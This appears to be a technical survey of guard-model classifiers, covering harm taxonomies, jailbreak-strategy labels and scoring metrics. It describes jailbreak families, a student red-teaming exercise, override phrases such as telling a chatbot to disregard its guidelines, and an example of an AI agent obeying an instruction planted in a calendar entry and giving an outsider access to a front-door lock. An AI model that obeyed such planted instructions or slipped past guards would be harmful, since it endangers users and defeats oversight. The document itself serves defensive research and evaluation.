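# Harm Categories and Jailbreak-Strategy Labels in Guard Models

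## What guard models label, and how the labels are scored

A guard model is a classifier that checks text against a safety policy. It is separate from the main language model in a chatbot or similar product, and may check users' prompts, the main model's responses, or both. Developers train the main model to refuse certain requests, but people keep finding prompts that get around this training, a practice called jailbreaking. A guard model adds a second check without changing the main model.

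*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, distinguishes guards that read the prompt before it reaches the main model, guards that monitor the main model's internal signals while it works, and guards that check the finished response before the user sees it. In its formal account, a guard returns "allow" or "block" for whatever it inspects, and on a block the system replaces the answer with a stock refusal. A jailbreak therefore succeeds only if the guard allows the exchange and the main model still writes something harmful. Screening the prompt avoids generating an answer that would be blocked, while screening the response can catch harm that the prompt did not reveal. Some developers do both. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for instance, describes a response guard that runs behind an earlier prompt guard, HaloGuard 1.0.

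Besides blocking a text, a developer can log the guard's output for a later audit, route the conversation to a different policy or model, or send it to a human moderator. The label "unsafe" is enough to block a text, but it gives a moderator little information. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) say their guard names kinds of harm for routing and audit logging. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard that returns a risk category first and writes an explanation only on demand, for audits or moderation review.

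### Verdict, harm and technique

A guard model may give a prompt up to three kinds of label. The verdict is the guard's final decision on whether the text is unsafe. Harm categories describe the damage the text could do, such as privacy violation or self-harm. A strategy label names the technique used to make the main model ignore its safety training, regardless of the intended harm. GLiGuard, a small guard from Fastino Labs, treats these as separate tasks, with 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies. For responses, it also predicts whether the main model refused or complied.

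This report uses one example throughout. A user asks a chatbot to write a threatening letter in the voice of a novel's villain. The letter is for the user's real former partner and must include her home address. A guard model should label the request unsafe and assign the harm categories threats, harassment and privacy. It should also assign the strategy label roleplay, because the user is using the villain's voice to get a letter that the chatbot would otherwise refuse to write.

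Now change the recipient. The same villain writes the same sort of letter to another character in the novel, who does not exist and lives nowhere. This is a harmless look-alike, a text that shares topic, wording or form with a harmful one and could hurt nobody. Harm and technique can vary independently, which gives four cases:

| | Strategy form present | Strategy form absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm present** | The villain's letter to the real former partner, with her address | The same threatening letter, requested outright |
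| **Harm absent** | The villain's letter to an invented character | A polite letter asking the former partner to return a bicycle |

The column headings use "strategy form" because a prompt can look like a jailbreak strategy without being one. Zaratiana and colleagues define their roleplay label as the use of fictional personas or scenarios to obtain responses that the model would otherwise refuse. By that definition, the novelist with an invented victim is not using a jailbreak strategy. A guard has to infer from the text alone whether the fiction is a pretext, so on prompts in the left-hand column it can either flag genuine fiction as a jailbreak or miss a jailbreak presented as fiction.

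Zaratiana and colleagues found both false positives and false negatives among GLiGuard's mistakes. The guard flagged as "unethical conduct" a harmless request for marketing help that opened with a stock jailbreak phrase. It also passed as safe several prompts that wrapped a harmful request in a long fictional plot. They read only a sample of the mistakes by hand, so the examples show that such errors happen, but not how often. The difficulty predates strategy labels. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, noted that "I will kill you" counts as violence in their scheme but may be acceptable in a story.

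The upper row matters just as much to people who run guards. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor keeps in production, and identifies the two kinds of threat that most often get past it. These are new jailbreak techniques, which are a problem of form, and harm categories missing from the guard's training, which are a problem of content. Requests in a missing category, such as those for help running gambling, are phrased unremarkably, and the guard lets them through because it wasn't trained on the topic. Sangfor's staff collect new techniques from client feedback, internal attack exercises and security forums, and look for missing categories in clusters of live traffic.

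### From content moderation to strategy labels

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025) notes that guards descend from tools for policing social media. The classifier that Markov and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2022 predicted eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus three especially severe subcategories. It had no label for technique. In December 2023, Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) turned a general-purpose language model with seven billion parameters into a guard. The guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", lists which of six categories were violated. Inan, Upasani and colleagues believed they were the first to treat prompts and responses as separate moderation tasks, and developers could swap in other categories by rewriting the guard's instructions. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes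 the guards that followed: NVIDIA's Aegis, with 13 risk categories; the Allen Institute's WildGuard, which also detects refusals; Google's ShieldGemma; and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in 2025. Jailbreak labels were added gradually. ToxicChat, a 2023 dataset of real conversations with a chatbot, had a single jailbreak label. IBM's Granite Guardian listed jailbreaking as one risk alongside violence, profanity and sexual content, so it could flag a prompt as a jailbreak but not identify the technique. GLiGuard and Opir, both from May 2026, have a separate list of techniques and allow several to apply at once.

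### One label or several

Single-label classification assigns exactly one label out of a set. Multi-label classification assigns any number of labels, each decided separately. Put formally, a single-label guard picks one element of the label set and a multi-label guard picks a subset, so with 14 categories the first has 14 possible answers and the second has 2¹⁴, or 16,384. (How a model arrives at its subset is a matter for a later section.)

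A guard model that can assign only one label must label the villain's letter as threats, harassment or privacy, even though all three apply. If it labels the letter as threats, a team that handles exposed home addresses won't see the case.

Unsafe texts often fall into more than one harm category, at least in test data. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) assembled a benchmark called GuardZoo from nine existing datasets and relabelled all 32,460 texts under 15 harm categories. Of the 16,423 unsafe texts, 5,776 (35.17%) fall into two or more categories. In one, an AI assistant reads a user's calendar, obeys an instruction that somebody has planted in an appointment, and gives an outsider permanent access to the user's front-door lock. This text is labelled for agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour. The share of texts with several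 labels depends on how narrowly the categories are defined. Mo and colleagues had merged some categories that often occur together, such as hate speech and discrimination, and keeping them separate would have produced more overlap.

Scoring a guard model requires gold labels, the labels that a dataset treats as correct. For GuardZoo, three commercial language models independently labelled every text. When all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories, their answer became the gold label. This happened for 20,133 texts, about 62% of the total. Human annotators chose the labels for the other 12,327.

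A gold label is a convention of the dataset, and it can be wrong. Zaratiana and colleagues found a benchmark prompt that asks for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a character in *The Lord of the Rings*. The prompt's gold label is "unsafe", so when GLiGuard labelled it "safe", which most readers would think right, its answer was scored as an error.

### Counting errors

A false positive is a safe text that the guard flags as unsafe, such as the letter to an invented character if the guard blocks it. A false negative is an unsafe text that the guard lets through. The same terms apply to single categories. If a guard puts the privacy label on a text that has no gold privacy label, that is a false positive for privacy, even if the text is unsafe on other grounds.

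With TP for true positives (unsafe texts correctly flagged), FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, the standard measures are:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unsafe texts that the guard catches;
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are.

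Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor measure of a guard because most harms are rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI, or 4 in 10,000. On 10,000 such prompts, a guard that labels everything safe makes 4 errors and is 99.96% accurate. A second guard that catches 3 of the 4 harmful prompts and raises 3 false alarms has the same accuracy, because it also makes 4 errors, but its F1 is 0.6, while the first guard's is zero. Markov and colleagues encountered this problem when they audited their human annotators, and they switched from agreement rates to F1 for each category.

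At fixed error rates, precision also falls as unsafe prompts become rarer, so a benchmark precision figure means little without the share of unsafe prompts in the benchmark. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports 91.8% precision and 90.5% recall for the smaller version of its prompt guard, with a false positive rate of 4.3% (the share of safe prompts flagged) and a false negative rate of 9.5% (the share of unsafe prompts missed). If live traffic had only 100 unsafe prompts in every 10,000 and the error rates stayed the same, the guard would catch about 90 of the unsafe prompts and flag about 426 of the 9,900 safe ones. Precision would fall to roughly 18%, meaning that more than four in five flagged prompts would be safe. The real false positive rate may well be lower, because benchmarks tend to contain more borderline prompts than ordinary traffic does.

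Many guards compute a score for a text and flag the text if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Inan and colleagues avoided choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. *YuFeng-XGuard* lets users set a different threshold for each category, so they can be stricter about threats than about profanity, for example.

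### Scoring the verdict and scoring the categories

Unsafe F1 measures how well a guard tells unsafe texts from safe ones, regardless of category. Category F1 measures how well it identifies the specific harms. If a guard marks the villain's letter unsafe but returns only "threats", one of the letter's three labelled harms, its verdict is correct but its category labels are incomplete. It has one true positive and two false negatives on categories, so its precision is 1, its recall is one third and its category F1 is 0.5.

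Over a whole dataset there are two usual ways to combine the categories. Macro category F1 computes an F1 for each category and takes the plain average, so every category weighs the same. Micro category F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all categories and computes one F1 from the totals, which gives common categories most of the weight. Imagine a test set in which 100 texts carry the label threats and 10 carry the label privacy:

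| | True positives | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats (common) | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Privacy (rare) | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.29 |
| Micro: counts pooled | 92 | 12 | 18 | 0.86 |
| Macro: average of the two F1 scores | | | | 0.59 |

The micro F1 of 0.86 looks good even though the guard misses eight of ten privacy violations. If the guard stopped using the privacy label, micro F1 would still round to 0.86, while macro F1 would drop from 0.59 to 0.45. However, macro averages are noisy. Catching one more privacy violation among the 110 texts would raise macro F1 from 0.59 to 0.65.

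Real test sets are at least this lopsided. Among the GuardZoo texts with a single harm category, 2,259 concern hate speech, discrimination or harassment and 70 concern child abuse. The gaps in performance can be just as wide. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which introduces a Chinese-language guard with 31 harm types, reports that existing guards differed by more than 50 F1 points between their best and worst categories. The project used its own test set and categories, which puts outside guards at a disadvantage, but a gap that large would not show in a pooled score if the weak categories were also rare.

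Mo and colleagues compute both category scores only on texts whose gold label is unsafe, to separate how well a guard names harms from how well it detects unsafe texts. Harmless texts that resemble harmful ones therefore don't affect the category scores. For example, a guard could label every villain's letter in a novel as threats, harassment and privacy without lowering its category F1. These errors would affect only unsafe F1 and the false positive rate.

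## How harm taxonomies are drawn up

Before a guard model is trained, someone decides which harms it should cover, including whether threats and harassment are separate categories and whether gambling counts as a harm. The harm taxonomy records these decisions. It determines which harms the guard can report and which of its answers count as mistakes.

### Where the categories come from

Developers often borrow their categories. Alibaba's team behind *YuFeng-XGuard* worried that creating its own list could introduce new biases and inconsistencies, so it adopted the taxonomy of S-Eval, a safety benchmark that Yuan and colleagues published in 2025. The version in YuFeng-XGuard has 9 broad dimensions divided into 28 categories, each with a one-sentence definition. Some definitions list crimes, such as money laundering and illegal fundraising under "Economic Crimes" or riots and illegal assemblies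 under "Social Disruption". Others cover behavior that has little to do with law, such as academic cheating and extreme selfishness under "Social Ethics".

Meta's current list for Llama Guard builds on hazards defined by MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. NVIDIA trained its first Aegis guard on top of Llama Guard. According to Stepanov and Smechov, NVIDIA refined its 13 categories into 12 core ones and nine finer risks for Aegis 2.0.

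Developers who reuse old datasets also have to convert the old labels. *SingGuard* (2026) describes how developers at the Chinese company Ant Group did this for a guard for text and images. They first matched each old label to one in their own taxonomy of 8 dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 risk types. A language model then checked every converted example against the new definitions, and the developers relabelled those that did not fit. For unlabelled and ambiguous examples, several models had to agree. A final check discarded examples with an inconsistent verdict and set aside those with only an inconsistent category as hard cases. On an internal test set labelled by humans, the process got the verdict right more than 90% of the time, though this figure does not cover the categories.

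Converting a dataset's labels to a new taxonomy can change whether a text is labeled safe or unsafe, as well as its category. YuFeng-XGuard's developers had one language model relabel their collected data under S-Eval's categories and a stronger model check the result. Some texts flipped from safe to unsafe or the reverse, because each source dataset had its own implicit standard. The developers filtered out a portion of these conflicting samples, which they put at about 10% of the data.

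Opir's taxonomy is much larger, with 16 top-level categories, 126 subcategories and 854 leaves, the most specific labels. Stepanov and Smechov do not explain where these came from or who reviewed them. Nine of the 16 top-level categories have exactly six times as many leaves as subcategories. Violence, self-harm, sexual content and child safety, for instance, each have five subcategories and 30 leaves. A list compiled from incidents or statutes would probably be less even, so a person or a language model may have filled in a template.

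*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a prompt guard from Astroware AI, with a taxonomy of 46 policies, 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. The developers call the taxonomy a constitution, after Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for which a language model generated training data from written rules. They name no outside reviewers for the policies. Many of their harmless examples refer to actual statutes, court cases and agencies, and a search-backed review found and corrected errors in roughly 3% of these references.

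### One letter under three taxonomies

The villain's letter from the previous section threatens a real former partner and gives her home address. Going by the published names and definitions, three of these taxonomies would label it differently:

| | The threat | The harassment | The home address |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval, as used in YuFeng-XGuard | Threats and Intimidation, under Hate Speech | Cyberbullying, but only if persistent and online | Personal Privacy, under Data Privacy |
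| Opir | Threats and intimidation, under toxicity | Harassment and abuse, under toxicity | A branch for personal information, privacy and intellectual property |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | Probably harassment and bullying, as no policy is named for threats | Harassment and bullying | Privacy violations |

A single threatening letter might not count as harassment under S-Eval's definitions, because "Cyberbullying" requires persistent conduct. Under HaloGuard 1.0's policies, the letter's threat and harassment probably share a label. A guard model trained on one of these lists and scored against the other can therefore lose points on the letter even if it applies the first list correctly.

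Some taxonomies have categories for topics that others leave out. HaloGuard 1.0 has policies for copyright infringement, disinformation and politically sensitive content. YuFeng-XGuard's 28 categories include trade secrets but not copyright, and they have no obvious place for a disinformation campaign unless it defames somebody or incites unrest. Taxonomies also place similar topics at different levels. Animal abuse is one of SingGuard's eight top-level dimensions, as is sexual content, while in Opir the description of animal cruelty is a single leaf category under graphic content.

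### Flat lists and hierarchies

A flat list puts every category on one level, as GLiGuard does with its 14. A hierarchy groups narrow categories under broad ones. In Opir's hierarchy, a threatening letter falls under toxicity, then threats and intimidation, then direct threats. An operator could use the top level for monthly statistics and the middle level to decide which team sees a case. Both uses are unaffected if the guard confuses two of the narrowest categories that share a parent.

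The drawback is that each category has only one parent, and the choice of parent can be odd. S-Eval's "Cybersecurity" dimension includes a physical security category that covers lock-picking, so a count of cybersecurity incidents by dimension would include questions about door locks. Opir lists direct threats under threats and intimidation, identity-based threats under hate, and bomb threats under violence, so anyone who wants all the threats has to look in three places.

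Labels at the bottom of a deep hierarchy can also be hard to tell apart. An annotator could justify labelling the villain's letter "direct threats", "menacing language" or "retaliation threats". Opir lists humiliation under harassment and "degradation or shaming" under psychological abuse, and many texts would fit both.

Not every leaf in a harm taxonomy describes something a guard should block. Opir's self-harm branch has a subcategory for acute distress, with leaves such as hopelessness and trauma disclosure. A user who writes about either may need support, but a rule that blocks every text with a self-harm label would block their message.

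### Categories for everything else

No list covers every harm, so some taxonomies include a category for the rest. HaloGuard 1.0 has a "general" policy for harmful requests that fit nowhere else. Opir has a branch called "other or uncertain", with two subcategories and 12 leaves. This name combines two situations that call for different responses. The taxonomy may need a new category if a text is clearly harmful but fits none of the existing ones, whereas someone should review the text again if it is unclear whether it is harmful.

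An "other" category does not help much with harms that the guard has never learned to detect. Even with such a category, Sangfor's guard would have had to classify gambling requests as harmful before it could label them "other".

Opir, GLiGuard, SingGuard and HaloGuard 1.0 also have explicit labels for harmless text. GLiGuard has a "benign" label in both its harm list and its strategy list. Opir has a whole branch for harmless texts on sensitive subjects, such as defensive cybersecurity, general medical information and replies that counter hate speech. These labels help mainly in training. If the word "malware" appears only in unsafe examples, a guard can learn to flag the word, and a harmless category gives developers a reason to collect counterexamples. Opir still has this problem. Stepanov and Smechov identify harmless texts that resemble harmful ones, from the OR-Bench benchmark, as the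 main weakness of its category labels, and plan to train on more such texts.

### A grade between safe and unsafe

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can also return a third verdict, "controversial". Other developers disagree about what it means. Zaratiana and colleagues say it covers ambiguous cases that depend on the policy, while *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the three grades as levels of severity. The two readings can conflict. Swearing is a minor matter everywhere, but a children's app would block it and a forum for adults might not. Detailed questions about lethal drug doses involve a grave harm, but a service for hospital pharmacists may have to answer them. A moderator who sees "controversial" needs to know whether to consult the company's policy or to treat the text as moderately harmful.

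The middle grade, "controversial", also complicates scoring. Many benchmarks accept only "safe" and "unsafe", so testers have to convert it into one or the other. Counting it as unsafe usually means the guard catches more harm but raises more false alarms, and counting it as safe has the opposite effect. Comparisons between guards therefore depend partly on this choice.

HaloGuard 1.0's developers assign each policy to one of four risk tiers by severity: critical, high, moderate or sensitive. Chemical weapons are in the critical tier, so the policy allows few harmless uses of the topic. Hate speech is in the sensitive tier, where context matters more and false alarms are a greater risk. The tiers guide how the developers compose the training data and choose thresholds, but the guard still returns only "safe" or "unsafe".

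### Two labels for privacy

GLiGuard has separate harm labels for "PII exposure" and "privacy violation". PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as names, addresses and card numbers. For both labels to be useful, each should apply to some texts that the other doesn't.

A request for help secretly tracking a partner's phone is a privacy violation, even if the text contains no personal data. A customer who pastes her own passport number into a chat to get help with a visa form exposes PII, but nobody has violated her privacy because she chose to share it. The villain's letter should get both the privacy and PII labels, since it reveals somebody else's address in order to frighten her.

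On this reading, PII exposure is about what a text contains and privacy violation about what one person does to another, so they need different responses. A chatbot could mask the passport number and answer the visa question, but it should refuse to help with the tracking.

GLiGuard's design makes this distinction hard to learn. Zaratiana and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a commercial language model, to write harm labels for their training data, but only for texts already marked unsafe. The visa question is safe, so an example like it would not have received the PII label. The label would then appear only on unsafe training texts, where it is most likely to overlap with privacy violation. One of GLiGuard's override rules also changes the verdict to unsafe whenever the guard assigns any harm label other than "benign". If the guard labelled the passport number as PII exposure, that rule would block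 the customer.

Other taxonomies use broader categories that don't require a choice between data exposure and surveillance. YuFeng-XGuard's "Personal Privacy" category covers attempts to elicit, expose or misuse personal information, so phone tracking fits only if a person's location counts as personal information. Opir puts data exposure, surveillance and intellectual property in one branch, so a stalking request and a request for a pirated film would share a top-level label.

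### Separate axes for separate questions

Another solution is to ask about content and conduct separately. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, take this approach with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Their monitor checks each action before the agent performs it. They describe a violation on four axes, following an earlier project called AgentDoG:

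- failure, or what the action violated (12 categories);
- fault, or how the agent went wrong (10 categories);
- harm, or what damage resulted (10 categories);
- source, or where the pressure to act unsafely came from (8 categories).

In an example from the previous section, an assistant read a planted instruction in a calendar and gave an outsider access to the user's front door. GuardZoo's three labels for this text do not identify which part was the cause and which the damage. An annotator using four axes would record the calendar entry as the source, obedience to an untrusted instruction as the fault, unauthorised access as the failure and the user's loss of physical security as the harm. A developer could then find every case that began with planted text, whatever damage followed.

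The four axes have 40 categories in total, which allow 12 × 10 × 10 × 8 = 9,600 combinations. A flat list would need a separate label for each combination to record the same information, although many combinations will never occur. However, using four axes means each violation requires four judgements. If an annotator got each one right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, all four would be right only about 66% of the time. Gu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for the annotation.

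Most of Opir's 16 top-level categories name kinds of damage, but one, AI system security and reliability, includes ways of attacking a language model. An attack aimed at obtaining private data therefore belongs in two categories, one for its method and one for the damage it could do.

### Taxonomies as plans for training data

HaloGuard 1.0 has 2,940 subcategories, most of which it never reports. They serve as instructions for a language model that writes the training examples. When it runs, the guard chooses from 75 labels, each combining a verdict with a policy. An unsafe label and a safe label for each of the 29 harmful policies, plus one label for each of the 17 policies on ordinary harmless text, would add up to 75. If the developers built the labels that way, the guard can report 29 kinds of harm.

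*HaloGuard 1.0* claims that its taxonomy is more than a hundred times finer than the 9 to 14 categories of earlier open guards. That figure compares its plan for generating data with the labels that other guards report. If the comparison used only the harms that each guard reports, the ratio would be two or three to one.

The plan gives each harmful subcategory a description, a list of words it shares with harmless texts, and a list of the harmless uses most easily confused with it. For example, the violence policy has a subcategory on choosing accelerants for arson. The harmless uses listed for it include fire investigation reports, forensic detection and fire-science teaching. The developers then vary the form of the request (direct, roleplay or hypothetical), the level of detail and the format of the answer. With three options for each, one subcategory yields up to 27 kinds of example.

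The developers give two main reasons for such narrow units. First, a language model asked for harmful prompts about a broad topic tends to write variations on a few obvious cases, and a list of subcategories forces it to cover less obvious ones. Second, a narrow harmful request has an identifiable harmless counterpart, a prompt with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. A counterpart is much easier to specify for choosing an accelerant, such as a question about how investigators detect one, than for "violence", where almost anything harmless could qualify.

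HaloGuard 1.0's developers required a twin for every harmful subcategory, and their software would not build the dataset if one was missing. They also kept each harmful prompt and its twin together, in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the guard could do well on a test prompt by recognising the topic from training. The finished dataset has 1,259,451 examples, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are ordinary harmless prompts.

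The twins use nine kinds of legitimate purpose, including legal, historical, journalistic and forensic ones. Fiction is not among them, so the villain's letter to an invented character would not be a twin. The dataset covers fiction separately, through creative-writing prompts and handcrafted examples meant to correct false alarms on fictional contexts. Unlike the twins, these are not guaranteed to include a harmless case for every harmful subcategory.

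When a taxonomy is used to plan training data, the number of labels in a branch can also determine how much data that branch receives. Opir's developers generated 30 unsafe prompts for every label. Across all three levels, the branch for biological, medical and environmental harm has 200 labels and the branch for self-harm has 36, so the first started with more than five times as many prompts. Stepanov and Smechov do not argue that its harms are five times as common or as serious. Later steps, such as adding outside datasets, may have changed the balance.

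To decide what new data to create, Gu and colleagues sort the monitor's training errors by category in each round and look for categories with too few confirmed violations. Language models playing specialists in areas such as security and operations then write new tasks to fill the gaps. Each unsafe task gets a harmless variant that differs in one detail, such as who receives a file or whether the agent has permission to send it.

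### HaloGuard 1.0's results

The 0.8-billion-parameter version of HaloGuard 1.0 averaged an unsafe F1 of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, and the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 92.1. PolyGuard-Qwen, the best of the other open guards in the comparison, averaged 87.0 with 7 billion parameters.

The paper reports two incompatible sets of error rates for the larger version. In the first, the larger version flags 3.5% of safe prompts and misses 9.6% of unsafe ones, compared with 4.3% and 9.5% for the smaller version, and the paper concludes that the extra size mainly reduces false alarms. In the second, the larger version's rates are 4.7% and 7.7%, and the paper concludes that the extra size mainly helps the model catch more harm.

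Neither set of figures isolates the effect of the taxonomy. The guards in the comparison differ in their base models and training data as well as their categories, and *HaloGuard 1.0* reports no ablation (an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest the same). Researchers could test the taxonomy's effect by training the same base model on two datasets of equal size, one generated from the 2,940 subcategories and the other from the 46 broad policies alone. A third dataset could keep the subcategories and leave out the twins.

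Familiarity with the benchmarks may also explain part of the lead. The developers used the published training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and both Aegis datasets, and four of the seven benchmarks come from those families. They excluded the test portions, but a guard can still learn a dataset's style and labelling habits. The larger guard led the best competitor by most on two benchmarks from these families, ToxicChat (8.9 points) and WildGuard's test set (7.3 points). However, it also led by 6.4 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which is not among the listed training sources, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

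The developers also reviewed 1,420 of the guard's apparent errors against their own constitution and decided that the benchmark label was wrong in 731 (51.5%). Among apparent misses, the share was 77%. One of these mislabelled prompts was a request for a joke about men, which a benchmark had marked harmful. Correcting the labels raised the smaller guard's F1 from 90.9 to 95.3. The developers call the corrected error rates conservative because they did not review every failure. But they reviewed no successes, so cases where the guard agreed with a wrong label still counted as correct. The correction also favours the guard because it replaces the benchmark's policy with the one the developers used to train it.

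Results in other languages give some reason to doubt that fine subcategories are enough. The developers used the same taxonomy in every language, translating the harmful prompts and their twins for each subcategory from English into 46 others. Yet the smaller guard flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English. The developers attribute this partly to a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data. But harmful examples make up even less of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, at 25.4%, and the guard flagged only 22.5% of safe prompts in those languages.

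## How jailbreak strategies are named and sorted

A strategy label gives different information from a harm category, because the same technique can serve very different aims. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2026) describes an exercise in which students tried to jailbreak a language model on nine tasks, including producing biased text, violating somebody's privacy and getting the model to reveal a hidden word. One technique, which presents a request as part of a harmless setting such as academic research, appeared in at least one successful attack on every task. A moderator could not tell from a label for that technique which harm was at stake, or whether there was any, since revealing the hidden word harmed nobody.

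AprielGuard, an eight-billion-parameter guard from the software company ServiceNow, judges harm and technique separately. Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025), in *AprielGuard*, call a prompt "adversarial" if it tries to manipulate the main model. Their training data contain examples of all four combinations:

| | Adversarial | Not adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe** | 71,972 | 59,224 |
| **Safe** | 21,076 | 175,442 |

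When AprielGuard labels a conversation, the harm label applies to the assistant's last reply and the adversarial label to the user's last message. A conversation labelled both safe and adversarial may therefore be one in which the user tried a jailbreak and the main model refused.

Guards designed for one of these questions often do badly on the other. Kasundra and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that Meta built to detect jailbreaks and similar attacks. It caught 77% of the attacks in their benchmarks but only 2% of the harmful texts. Llama Guard 3, which has no dedicated jailbreak detection, caught 68% of the harmful texts and 37% of the attacks.

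### Sorting by why an attack works

An early scheme, proposed in 2023 by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, sorted jailbreaks by the weakness in safety training that they exploit. The first weakness is "competing objectives", where a prompt sets one of the model's goals, such as following instructions, against its training to refuse. The second is "mismatched generalization", where the model can understand a request but its safety training did not cover the form the request takes, such as a cipher or a language with little training data.

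The distinction helps developers of the main model because the two weaknesses call for different changes in training, but it is harder to use as a label for prompts. The villain's letter might succeed because staying in character competes with refusing, or because safety training included few real threats presented as fiction. The prompt is the same in both cases, so a guard cannot distinguish them from the prompt alone.

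### Sorting by what users write

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) draws on real prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers picked out jailbreak tactics by hand, used GPT-4 to find more, and grouped the tactics into clusters. Common themes included role play, coded language, fictional characters and the denial of ethical constraints.

This approach finds techniques that a theorist might not think of. It also shows how many there are. The most common tactics made up only a small fraction of the total, so a list of the top dozen would leave most of them unnamed. But someone still has to decide where one technique ends and another begins. "Role play", "fictional character" and "detailed character" all appear among the common themes, and a guard's developer could reasonably treat them as one label or three.

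Logs of people chatting with a model mostly record what users typed themselves, so they are a poor place to find instructions that outsiders have planted in web pages or calendars for AI agents to read.

### Sorting by mechanism

A third approach groups techniques by mechanism, meaning how a prompt gets around the safeguards. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2025) sorted 50 strategies into seven families in the first version of *Guarding the Guardrails*, drawing on earlier taxonomies and the attacks in their own exercise. The 2026 version has the same families. The table gives the number of conversations in which each family appeared.

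| Family | What the prompt does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role or setting in which its restrictions seem not to apply | 696 |
| Goal conflict | Gives the model an aim that competes with refusing | 624 |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model with a long or complicated context | 289 |
| Persuasion | Appeals to logic, authority, emotion or urgency, or applies pressure | 250 |
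| Data poisoning | Steers the conversation through gradual escalation, bad examples or false premises | 198 |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the wording of the request | 139 |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access, or claims that the restrictions are already off | 100 |

Here, "data poisoning" means corrupting the conversation that the model is reading, though the term usually refers to tampering with training data.

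Two of the families correspond to the weaknesses that Wei and his co-authors described. Goal conflict exploits competing objectives, and obfuscation exploits mismatched generalization.

The conversations come from a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Forty-eight master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a language model trained on Italian and English. They worked mainly in Italian and produced 1,364 conversations, each with about three attacking prompts. The attack succeeded in 185 conversations.

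Giarrusso and colleagues then labelled the conversations by hand, giving most of them several labels to record combinations of techniques. The seven family counts add up to 2,296. The researchers also used two labels outside the families. One covers 110 conversations in which a student asked directly, without any technique. The other covers 51 that relied mainly on triggers earlier researchers had found by automatic search.

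The researchers refined the taxonomy on these same conversations, so its fit to them is weak evidence that it would fit others. The counts also depend on what a group of students knew and could try in two hours against one fairly small model. Impersonation appeared in 51% of the conversations, but that figure may be quite different among experienced attackers or users of a commercial chatbot.

Some boundaries between families are also blurred. Claiming to be a medical expert counts as persuasion, while claiming to be the system's administrator counts as privilege escalation. Giarrusso and colleagues note that hiding a harmful request inside a summarising or rewriting task, which they class as goal conflict, overlaps with cognitive overload.

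As with harm categories, a hierarchy reduces some of these problems. The villain's letter could count as "role play", because the chatbot speaks as a character, or as "fictional framing", because the prompt presents the request as part of a story. Both techniques belong to the impersonation family, so two annotators who chose different techniques would still agree on the family.

### GLiGuard's eleven strategy labels

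GLiGuard's strategy labels form a flat list. The table lists each label with a shortened version of Zaratiana and colleagues' definition and the closest family in the Sapienza taxonomy, though these matches are approximate.

| GLiGuard label | Definition | Closest family |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Adding instructions to the input to override the model's intended behaviour | Goal conflict |
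| Jailbreak attempt | Telling the model outright to drop its safety rules | Goal conflict |
| Instruction override | Telling the model to disregard system instructions or safety guidelines | Goal conflict |
| Policy evasion | Subtly rephrasing or framing a request to avoid filters | Obfuscation or impersonation |
| Roleplay bypass | Using a fictional persona or scenario | Impersonation |
| Hypothetical bypass | Presenting the request as hypothetical, academic or a thought experiment | Impersonation |
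| Obfuscated attack | Disguising the request with a code, cipher or altered spelling | Obfuscation |
| Social engineering | Using emotional appeals, claims of authority or trust | Persuasion |
| Multi-step attack | Escalating gradually over several turns | Data poisoning |
| System prompt exfiltration | Trying to extract the model's hidden instructions | None |
| Data exfiltration | Trying to extract training data or other internal information | None |

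A prompt that tells a chatbot to disregard its safety guidelines fits three labels. It is a prompt injection because it adds an instruction meant to override the model's intended behaviour, a jailbreak attempt because it asks the model to drop its safety rules, and an instruction override because it commands the model to disregard its guidelines.

The three definitions are nearly nested. Every jailbreak attempt, as defined, is also an instruction override, and every instruction override is also a prompt injection. A broader label can apply without the narrower ones. Telling a bank's chatbot to disregard an instruction to discuss only bank accounts is an instruction override but hardly an attempt to remove safety rules. If somebody puts a command in a calendar entry without mentioning any existing instructions, only "prompt injection" clearly fits.

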